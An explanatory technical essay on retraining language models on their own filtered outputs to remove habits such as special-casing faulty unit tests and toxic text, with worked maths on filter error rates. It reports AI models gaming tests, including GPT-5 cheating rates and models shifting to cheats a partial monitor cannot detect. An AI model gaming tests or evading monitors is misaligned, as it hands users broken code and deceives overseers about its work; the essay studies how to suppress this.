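# Removing unwanted behaviours from language models by retraining them on their own filtered outputs

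## The procedure and where it came from

In rejection sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many answers from a language model, discard those that fail some check, and train the model further on the rest. They have mostly used the method to make models better at tasks like mathematics, but it can also train a model out of habits such as flattering users or cheating on tests.

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and supplies tests for the code to pass. One test is wrong and passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, but the model can pass every test by adding one line that returns "False" whenever the input is 7. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this example and calls the trick special-casing, because the code checks for the exact test and returns a different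 result for it.

Suppose the model does this in 20% of its answers when a test is faulty. Real rates can be lower or higher. Zhong and colleagues planted contradictions between the instructions and the tests in two collections of coding tasks and told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass meant cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the short algorithmic tasks and 76% of the tasks from large software projects. These figures count every kind of cheating, not only special cases. Newer models still hard-code answers to tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this among the ways coding agents often cheat.

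### One round on the coding model

The developers collect 1,000 programming tasks, each with one faulty test, and sample ten answers to each. These 10,000 answers are the candidates, and about 2,000 of them will contain a special case. The sampling has to be random enough for the ten answers to differ, and developers control this randomness through a setting called temperature. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common values and reports that successful runs have used 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

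Next comes the filter, which is whatever decides which candidates stay. It might be a person, a rule that searches the code for values copied from the tests, or a judge, meaning a language model with a prompt that asks whether the program special-cases a test. A perfect filter would drop the 2,000 and keep the other 8,000. (Some of those will have ordinary bugs, and a developer who also cares about skill will want a separate check for these.)

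Here, keeping only the programs that pass the tests would train the model only on cheating. Tests are an obvious filter for code, but only a program that cheats can pass the faulty test, so this filter would discard all 8,000 of the others.

The developers then retrain the model on the 8,000 pairs of task and program. Finally, they give the retrained model new tasks with faulty tests, sample again and count the special cases. They also need to count working programs on ordinary tasks, because a model that has stopped writing usable code has also stopped special-casing. One pass through these steps is a round. Sampling can take up much of the compute for a round. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that sampling ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts requires a million generations, of which best-of-ten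 selection keeps only 100,000 as training examples.

### What the training step changes

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

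$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

So for the prime-number task, the model has a probability distribution over all possible programs rather than a single answer. The 20% is the total probability of the programs that contain a special case, averaged over the tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities, so as to make given example answers more likely. With $N$ examples it lowers the loss

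$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, but its dataset is much smaller and of higher quality.

This formula does not include the 2,000 discarded programs. Patel considers that a weakness of the method, since the model gets no signal about what was wrong with them. Their probability can fall only because probabilities sum to one, so raising the total probability of the kept programs lowers the total for all others. The formula does not ensure that the special-cased programs lose the most probability.

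The candidates in the example are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current model ("policy" is the reinforcement learning word for the model). Programs written by human engineers would not be on-policy, and the 8,000 kept programs no longer are once training has changed the model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, give one reason to prefer fresh samples, which is that a fixed dataset would have to cover everything the best possible model might produce, and there are far too many possible outputs for that.

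Reinforcement learning from a learned reward is a better-known related method, which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, for instance by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use these to train a reward model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they repeatedly sample answers from the latest version of the model, score them, and update the model to raise the score. Unlike in the filtering procedure, bad answers also contribute to training, because the update can directly lower their probability.

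*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, compares the breadth and depth of rejection sampling with those of PPO, long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. Rejection sampling is broader because it draws many answers to each prompt, while PPO draws only one. PPO is deeper because it keeps updating the model as it samples, instead of drawing every answer from one fixed version. These differences shrink when developers repeat the sampling and retraining, as Meta did.

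### What developers keep, and how often they repeat

The round above keeps every candidate that passes the filter, so a task may contribute ten programs or none. Best-of-n selection instead keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates for each prompt. Lambert also describes keeping the highest-scoring answers from the whole pool. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four answers each, the top five answers include two to one prompt and none to another.

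The choice between best-of-n selection and a pass-or-fail filter matters for removing a behaviour, because best-of-n keeps an output for every task. If the coding model special-cases all ten attempts at a difficult task, best-of-n trains it on the best-looking cheat, while a pass-or-fail filter drops the task.

Developers can stop after one round of filtering and retraining, or repeat the process by sampling again from the retrained model. The repeated version is also called expert iteration, a term from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which applied the method to the board game Hex. A slow search (the expert) found good moves, and a fast neural network (the apprentice) learned to imitate them. The improved network then guided a stronger search. With language models, sampling many answers and filtering them replaces the search.

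Filtering pretraining text is a different practice, in which developers remove human-written documents before training the model, hoping that it never learns the unwanted behaviour. This requires no samples from the model.

Filtering answers at the time of use is a different procedure, although it often goes by the same name. A system generates n answers and shows the user the best one. Lambert stresses that this kind of best-of-n sampling does not modify the model. With such a filter, users of the coding model might see no special cases, but the model would still produce them in 20% of its answers, and they would reach users if somebody switched the filter off. Every request would also require n generations. Dong and colleagues present their method as a way of training the model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have picked.

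### A short history

The name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it refers to a method for sampling from a distribution that cannot be sampled directly. The method draws samples from an easier distribution and discards those that fail a test. Patel traces the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951.

Inspired by expert iteration, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to reasoning in language models in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, write out its reasoning before each answer, kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned on it and repeated. Each round of training started again from the original model to avoid overfitting. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. Problems that GPT-J never solved contributed nothing to training,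 so they gave it the correct answer as a hint, collected the reasoning it then produced, and left the hint out of the training example.

In April 2023 Dong and colleagues replaced the answer key with a reward model. Part of their method's appeal was that it can load one model at a time, whereas PPO typically has to hold four in memory at once. In July Meta used the procedure in a major release, *Llama 2*. It used rejection sampling alone for the early rounds of preference training and added PPO on top only after the fourth version. Meta sampled only from the largest model and trained the smaller ones on those outputs, so only the largest was self-trained, meaning trained on outputs from itself or an earlier version of itself. In December *Beyond Human Data* (2023) reported large gains in mathematics and coding from a version of another such method, ReST. Repeated rounds led to overfitting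 in ReST and lost skills in Llama 2.

The procedure has since become routine. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, reports generating four candidates per query, keeping about a million examples after filtering, and retraining from a clean pretrained checkpoint. In the newer edition of his chapter *Rejection Sampling*, published by Manning, Lambert calls the procedure "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field.

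Most of this work aimed to improve skill or general quality. Dong and colleagues mention discarding samples with undesired behaviour, but they filtered with a general reward model that ranked answers without targeting any particular fault. Work on removing a specific behaviour is scarcer, and much of it is recent, apart from some detoxification experiments with self-generated text in 2022. *IR³* (2026) proposes sampling varied candidates, scoring each higher for legitimate quality and lower for exploiting flaws in the reward, and fine-tuning on the top scorers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) aimed to prevent cheating. Researchers took an already filtered training set, removed every example that still contained cheating, and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout a later stage of reinforcement learning.

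### When the aim is to remove something

Showing that training has removed a behaviour is harder than showing that it has taught a skill, which a developer can do by pointing to solved problems. A run of clean answers is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone, because a model that special-cases 1% of the time will still produce 300 clean answers in a row about once in twenty tries. The rate also depends heavily on how the task is worded. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by changing only the wording of the instructions.

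Filtering does little to remove a behaviour that is already rare, though it is most useful for teaching skills that are rare. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, the filter turns a 1% success rate into a training set made up entirely of solutions. But if the coding model special-cases once in 5,000 answers, the 10,000 candidates contain about two special cases, and removing them barely changes the training set. Researchers who want plenty of bad examples have to collect them on purpose. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) planted a cheating habit in a model, sampled 50 answers per prompt and kept only the cheating ones, the reverse of the usual filter. This was done to get openings that reliably lead to cheating, the behaviour to be suppressed.

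The filter must also be able to recognise the unwanted behaviour. A filter for arithmetic can compare the final number with an answer key, but there is no key for whether a model cheated on a coding task, so a judge has to read the code. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks and 42–65% on the complex ones.

Filtering outputs for general quality is a poor substitute for checking them for the unwanted behaviour itself. One experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used an independent reward model to select outputs from models with known faults, then fine-tuned the models on the selected outputs. For the reward-hacking fault, misalignment fell in 13 of 20 runs, but twenty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

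Self-training can also spread a habit that nobody thought to filter for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality had favoured such words, and many examples containing them appeared in a later model's fine-tuning data. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature-words, so the effect of filtering alone is unclear from this case. Even this simple filter needed care, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

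A filter that recognises only part of a behaviour may leave the rest in place. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers ran reinforcement learning with a monitor that could detect only some kinds of cheating. When they filtered out the cheating it detected, the model went on cheating, almost exclusively in the undetectable ways. Reinforcement learning still rewards every cheat the monitor misses. One round of pass-or-fail filtering does not reward missed cheats, but it keeps them in the training set as examples for the model to imitate.

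## What filtering does to the model, in numbers

Two kinds of filter error limit how far one round can lower the rate of special-casing. The miss rate is the share of bad candidates that the filter accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good candidates that it discards.

### The filtered distribution

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, before retraining, gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts that output. For a fixed rule this is always 0 or 1, while for a judge whose verdict varies from run to run it lies somewhere between. The accepted outputs then follow the distribution

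$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,a(x,y).$$

$Z(x)$ is the overall acceptance rate for the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one again. With a fixed rule, the surviving outputs keep their relative probabilities, so a program that was twice as likely as another still is. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) used this distribution as the explicit target when training a model to prove theorems.

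Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards $q$. Suppose for now that it gets there exactly. Write $b$ for the probability of a bad output, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false rejection rate. Bad outputs pass the filter with total probability $bm$ and good ones with $(1-b)(1-f)$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $Z$ and gives the new odds, meaning the chance of a bad output divided by the chance of a good one:

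$$\frac{b'}{1-b'} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{m}{1-f}.$$

If the coding model that special-cases 20% of the time produces 10,000 candidates, a filter with a miss rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5% keeps 200 of the 2,000 special-cased programs and 7,600 of the other 8,000. Special-cased programs make up 2.6% of what remains, so that is the retrained model's rate. Each round multiplies the odds of special-casing by 0.105, so a second round with the same error rates lowers the rate to 0.28%.

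Misses raise the final rate of unwanted behaviour more than false rejections do. Halving the miss rate in this example would give 1.3% after one round instead of 2.6%. Raising the false rejection rate tenfold, to 50%, would increase the result only to 4.8%, though it would also throw away half the good data. With a miss rate of 50%, well within the range of Zhong and colleagues' judges on complex tasks, one round would reduce the model's rate from 20% only to 11.6%.

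The rate falls whenever $m < 1-f$, meaning that the filter accepts a larger share of good outputs than of bad ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same condition for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. They state it as $J > 0$, where $J = (1-f) - m$ is Youden's index. When they trained a small model on Python tasks and randomly corrupted the pass-or-fail results, its accuracy rose if $J$ was positive and fell if $J$ was negative. They conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, noise mostly changes how fast the model learns rather than the final result.

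However, $J$ weights misses and false rejections equally, and the difference between them matters for a filter. The filter in the example has $J = 0.85$. A filter with no misses and 15% false rejections has the same $J$, but with an exact fit it would remove the behaviour in a single round. A weaker version of this asymmetry appears in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, lists a result from the experiments of Rad and colleagues at $J = 0.3$. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 with clean results.

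### When the same cheat always gets through

The 0.28% figure assumed that every special-cased program has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, but the misses often follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of the special-cased programs hide the test value in a lookup table, and the filter accepts all of these and catches all the others. The average miss rate is still 10%, and the first round still ends at 2.6%.

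But every remaining special case now uses a lookup table, so the miss rate in the second round is 100%. The odds go up by a factor of $1/0.95$ and the rate rises to 2.7%. It reaches 2.8% after the third round and 4.0% after the tenth, and after 45 rounds the model would be back at 20%. The rise comes from the false rejections, because each round discards 5% of the good programs and none of the lookup tables. (If the filter always rejected the same 5% of good programs, those would be gone after the first round, and the rate would stay at 2.6%.)

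If the model fits the filtered data exactly in every round, $t$ rounds multiply each output's original probability by $a^t$ before normalisation, where $a$ is the probability that the filter keeps that output. With a fixed rule, $a$ is 0 or 1, so rounds after the first change nothing. Repeating the procedure with the same rule can help only if the earlier training did not fully fit the filtered data.

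Studies of reinforcement learning also find that the pattern of errors matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, but wrongful acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stall it or make it collapse. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts such outcomes well.

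However, blind spots do not always grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that were too lenient but still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones on average. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not increase in any of three model families, and in one it drifted down. If a filter's blind spot is modest, the rate of unwanted behaviour may therefore be more likely to stop falling than to rise again.

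### Two models with the same average

The odds formula applies to each prompt separately, but the 20% in the example is an average over 1,000 tasks. Two models could have that same average if Model A special-cases 20% of the time on every task, while Model B special-cases every time on 200 of the tasks and never on the other 800.

With ten candidates per task, the filter with 10% random misses keeps about 7,800 programs from each model, including 200 special cases. In model A's training set, a typical task has seven or eight good programs and perhaps one special case. In model B's, the 200 troublesome tasks have about one program each, always a special case. The odds of special-casing on those tasks are therefore still infinite, and model B's overall rate is still 20% after an exact fit.

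A perfect filter would not help model B either. It would discard every output from the 200 tasks, where $Z$ is zero and the filtered distribution is undefined, and keep every output from the other 800, where the model already behaves well.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that reinforcement learning has the same limit. They argue that if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will overcome that.

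Most tasks will fall between these extremes. On a task where the model special-cases 95% of the time, the odds of special-casing are 19 to 1, and successive rounds of the example filter would bring the rate down to 67%, 17% and 2.2%. This calculation assumes there are plenty of good candidates, but with only ten samples per task, about six in ten such tasks would have none.

In experiments on skills, the data kept after filtering can come mostly from easier problems. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 candidate answers for each of 100 counting problems. Of these problems, 34 were hard for the model, which solved them in at most one in eight attempts. The hard problems supplied 595 of the 7,961 correct answers kept, and five problems had no correct answers. *Phantom Gains* (2026) looked at problems that the original model almost never solved. Self-training made 0–2 of them solvable,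 while training on answers from an external teacher made 8–11 solvable.

### Why very rare behaviour leaves almost no signal

A model at the other extreme special-cases once in 5,000 answers. A perfect filter and an exact fit to the filtered answers would remove the habit in one round. But training gets close to an exact fit only if there is a signal driving it there, and that signal is tiny when the filter removes only one answer in 5,000.

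If a fraction $b$ of a model's outputs are bad and it stops producing them, the probability of each remaining output rises by a factor of $1/(1-b)$. The fine-tuning loss therefore falls by $-\ln(1-b)$ per answer, which is 0.22 when $b$ is 20% and 0.0002 when $b$ is one in 5,000. In the second case, training can lower the loss much further by memorising the particular programs in the dataset.

Training on filtered outputs removes a behaviour more slowly as the behaviour gets rarer, as a toy model shows. The model has a single adjustable number $z$, the log-odds of special-casing, and is trained on good programs with a fixed step size. If $b$ is the current rate of special-casing, the derivative of $\ln(1-b)$ with respect to $z$ is $-b$, so each step lowers $z$ in proportion to $b$. Going from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 860 times as many steps as going from 20% to 10%.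 Real networks share their weights across many behaviours, so they could do better or worse than this.

Reinforcement learning has this problem too. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a bound showing that prompts with a pass rate near 0 or 1 give no training signal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples that output, which happens less often as training succeeds. They therefore train a second model to find bad outputs, so that the first always has some to learn from.

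### The first step is a reinforcement learning step

Suppose the developers fine-tuned the coding model on all 10,000 candidates without filtering. Each example would contribute the gradient of its own log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that makes that example more likely. Averaged over everything the model might produce, these directions cancel:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

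The first equality holds because $\nabla \ln p = \nabla p / p$, and the second because probabilities always sum to one. On average, unfiltered self-training therefore doesn't move the model in any direction, so any systematic change comes from the filter.

The cancellation is exact only on average, and only when sampling at a temperature of exactly one. Any finite batch still moves the model a little at random. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that when developers keep resampling and retraining, this random movement lowers the expected variety of the model's outputs, even though the average change in the weights is zero. According to *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), sampling at a temperature slightly below one has nearly the same average effect as training the model to be more certain of its next token. Lambert's usual range of 0.7 to 1.0 is mostly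 below one, so in practice unfiltered self-training tends to make a model more certain.

Now put the filter back. The average gradient over accepted outputs is

$$\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_y a(x,y)\,\nabla p(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla Z(x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The simplest reinforcement learning method, the policy gradient, multiplies the gradient of each sampled output's log-probability by its reward and averages the results. If the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the average is $\nabla Z(x)$. For any one prompt, the first step of fine-tuning on fresh accepted samples therefore points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step, differing only in length. Davis and Recht describe most reinforcement learning on language models as supervised learning on the model's own outputs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already written rejection sampling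 fine-tuning and several reinforcement learning algorithms as one formula, in which they differ in the source of the data and the weight of each example.

This seems to conflict with Patel's objection that filtering gives the model no signal from its bad answers. Reinforcement learning normally subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, so that rejected outputs get negative weights and training directly lowers their probability. But subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected step, because it only subtracts a multiple of the average gradient above, which is zero.

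In the toy model, with 20% bad outputs and a perfect filter, a policy-gradient step without a baseline lowers $z$ by 0.16 times the step size, all of it due to accepted programs. With a baseline of 0.8, accepted programs contribute 0.032 and rejected ones 0.128, so the total is still 0.16. A good baseline does reduce how much the step varies from batch to batch.

### What happens after the first step

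After the first step the training examples are no longer on-policy, and fine-tuning on them keeps pulling the model towards the same target, $q$. As Kruszewski and colleagues note, the pool of examples is also finite, so a model can overfit to it. Drawing new samples from the current model avoids both problems, and in Chaudhry's experiment it closed about 30% of the gap between filtering and GRPO.

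Policy-gradient training without other constraints has no such fixed target, because every distribution of only accepted outputs earns the full reward. Suppose the coding model writes one good style of program 50% of the time, another 30% of the time, and special-cases the other 20% of the time. Fitting a perfectly filtered dataset exactly would give the two good styles 62.5% and 37.5%. In the idealised model of GRPO that Rad and colleagues study, the initially more common style eventually reaches 100%.

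Subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the average update unchanged only when the outputs come from the current model. With older samples, it also adds a push away from the model that produced them. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so training can push down rejected outputs indefinitely and wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that dropping the negative examples leaves an objective with an upper bound, which makes training stable. Filtering therefore loses some information but allows old samples to be reused safely.

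The methods also weight prompts differently. If developers pool all accepted programs, as in the running example, each prompt contributes in proportion to its acceptance rate. The first step then follows the sum of $\nabla Z(x)$ over prompts, as the plain policy gradient does. If they average within each prompt first, every prompt contributes $\nabla Z(x)/Z(x)$. Davis and Recht show that this amounts to maximising the average logarithm of the acceptance rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for that objective because it gives hard prompts more weight. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With many samples per prompt, the weights on $\nabla Z(x)$ are as follows.

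| Method | Weight | Acceptance rate 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accepted outputs, or plain policy gradient | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average within each prompt | $1/Z$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{Z(1-Z)}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |

For a rare unwanted behaviour, the relevant column is the last one, where GRPO gives the most weight. In practice much of this advantage disappears, because with eight samples per prompt and a bad-output rate of 1%, 92% of the groups contain no bad output and so produce no gradient. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting over another.

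### The hard filter as a limiting case

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward usually includes a penalty for drifting from the old model. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new model. The divergence is zero if the two models agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Training then maximises the average reward $r$ minus $\beta D(\pi \,\|\, p)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution has a known form:

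$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a reward of 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, this multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by $e^{-1/\beta}$. A model that behaves badly 20% of the time would then do so 8.4% of the time for $\beta = 1$, 3.3% for $\beta = 0.5$ and about 0.001% for $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of a bad output also approaches zero, and the good outputs keep their relative probabilities. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the limit is exactly the distribution $q$ produced by a perfect filter.

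An imperfect filter corresponds to a penalty $\beta$ above zero. The example filter multiplies the odds by 0.105, which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ for $\beta \approx 0.44$, and two rounds with random misses correspond to half that value. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for graded rewards in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their selector picks one of many candidates with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's reward. If each retraining fits the selected outputs exactly, $t$ rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1/t$.

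A pass-or-fail threshold on a reward model's score does not distinguish a barely acceptable output from an excellent one. A filter can use the full score by accepting outputs with a probability that depends on it. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) accept a candidate with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates. With a very large $\beta$, the filter accepts everything, and with a $\beta$ near zero, it keeps only the top-scoring output. They advise a larger $\beta$ when the reward model is less reliable.

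Even with the same target, fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty handle an imperfect fit differently. Fine-tuning minimises $D(q \,\|\, \pi)$, while reinforcement learning minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. If the retrained model matches $q$ except that it still special-cases 1% of the time, this adds only 0.01 nats to the first divergence. The second grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the target's probability of special-casing also approaches zero. Fine-tuning therefore penalises leftover bad behaviour less than reinforcement learning does, but penalises the loss of good outputs more.

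### How far the model has to move

A perfect filter raises the probability of every surviving output by a factor of $1/Z$, so its divergence from the old model is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln Z.$$

Filtering changes a model's output distribution for a prompt from $p$ to $q$, and the divergence $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the share of outputs the filter accepts. If the filter rejects 20% of outputs, the divergence is 0.22 nats, and if it rejects all of them, the divergence is infinite. No distribution $s$ that contains only accepted outputs can have a smaller divergence from $p$, because $D(s \,\|\, p) = D(s \,\|\, q) - \ln Z$ and $D(s \,\|\, q)$ is never negative. A small divergence suggests that training has left the model's other abilities largely intact.

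For best-of-n selection, researchers have commonly given the divergence as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.40 nats for the best of ten. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when scores have no ties and each output is very unlikely. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

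How far best-of-ten selection moves the coding model depends on the score. If the score only records whether a program special-cases a test, and ties are broken at random, the model moves about 0.22 nats, almost the same as with a perfect filter. A detailed score for general quality rarely produces ties, so the model moves close to 1.40 nats. That is about six times as far, and mostly towards whatever else the score rewards, including anything it rewards by mistake.

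## Producing the examples to train on

So far, the candidates have been the coding model's ordinary answers to tasks with a faulty test. Filtering these answers fails on any task where the model special-cases every time, because there are no good answers to keep. Developers can get good examples for such tasks by changing how they produce the candidates. They can tell the model not to special-case, then delete that instruction before training. They can take the program the model writes when all the tests are correct, and train the model to write the same program when one test is faulty. Or they can have a model rewrite the special-cased programs to remove the special-casing.

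### Sampling the model as it is

Sampling from the model as usual is the simplest way to produce examples and changes the model least. It needs no special prompts or second model. If the filter is perfect, training targets the distribution closest to the model's original one among those with no bad outputs.

In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) used this method, which they called SGEAT, to reduce toxic language. Their models ranged from 126 million to 530 billion weights and had only been pretrained, so they continued text rather than answering a user. Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 1,000 tokens. The researchers scored the texts for toxicity with Perspective API, an online classifier, and fine-tuned each model on the least toxic half of its own texts.

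An earlier method, DAPT, used the same classifier to filter existing web text. It started from 7.5 million documents and kept the least toxic 2%, which left about three times as many training texts as SGEAT used. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues had each model continue about 100,000 openings, 25 times each. The toxicity columns below give the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

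| Model size | Toxicity before | DAPT | SGEAT | Perplexity before | DAPT | SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.8 | 18.0 | 19.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

SGEAT reduced toxicity more at every size, but it also raised perplexity more. Perplexity may exaggerate the damage, because it was measured on text from the pretraining data, which is probably more like web text than like a model's own writing. Average accuracy on nine other tasks hardly changed for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and fell from 64.6% to 62.6% for the largest. Larger models were also harder to detoxify. Training the largest for five passes over the data instead of three lowered its toxicity to 39%, but its accuracy fell to 58.8%. Doubling the self-generated text worked better, giving 41% toxicity and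 62.0% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why self-generated text did better. First, the model is already likely to write such text, so training on it raises the probability of the non-toxic part of the model's usual output, whereas much web text is unlike anything the model would produce. Second, self-generated text reduces exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model trained on other people's text learns to continue their words but in use has to continue its own. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

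The same classifier chose the training texts and graded the results, so the models might have learned to get low toxicity scores from it without becoming less toxic. To check this, the researchers had people rate continuations from 19 models, and the ratings agreed closely with the classifier's scores (correlation 0.97). But the classifier has a known bias toward giving higher toxicity scores to text that mentions historically underrepresented groups, so SGEAT may have discarded harmless text about them.

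The 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity fell from 51% to 26% on non-toxic openings, but only from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. None of its training texts showed a harmless continuation of a toxic opening, because the researchers had used the least toxic text they had as the openings. Developers probably need to include provocations in the training examples to change how a model responds to them.

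### Adding a steering prompt and then removing it

A steering prompt is an instruction given to the model during sampling, then removed or changed for training. For the coding model, it might be "Never write code that checks for a particular test". Wording like this can have a large effect, as Zhong and colleagues found when they changed GPT-5's instructions.

Steering prompts help most on tasks where good answers are rare. If the model special-cases a task 95% of the time, ten ordinary samples will often contain no good program. If a steering prompt lowers that rate to 20%, the chance that all ten samples are bad falls to about one in ten million. The developers filter the programs as before, remove the steering prompt, and train the model on the task alone paired with each remaining program.

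However, steering changes what the model learns. With the instruction $c$ in place, the candidates come from $p(y \mid c, x)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$, and the target after filtering is

$$q_c(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid c, x)\,a(x,y)}{Z_c(x)},$$

where $Z_c(x)$ is the acceptance rate under the instruction. This differs from the model's ordinary distribution even if the filter accepts everything, so training moves the model towards acting as if the instruction were always there. If the instruction also makes programs longer, or fills them with comments about honest testing, the model will learn that too. A judge that looks only for special cases will not remove it.

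A steering prompt can also make the examples too similar. Wang and colleagues started every text with one hand-written prompt based on Perspective's definition of toxicity. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this gave a toxicity of 43%, compared with 38% without a prompt. They blame the lack of variety for the worse result. Their best version, at 37%, used many different prompts made from the first halves of the least toxic unprompted texts.

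OpenAI uses a steering prompt in deliberative alignment, a method for teaching safety rules to models that reason before answering. Developers put the relevant rules in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) and sample reasoning and answers that refer to them. A judge with access to the rules discards unsafe answers, and the developers fine-tune the model on the remaining examples with the system prompt removed. The references to the missing rules are kept intentionally, because they teach the model what the rules are. In other uses, developers would want to filter out examples that refer to a missing prompt, such as a program with the comment "as instructed, no special cases", which makes little sense without the instruction.

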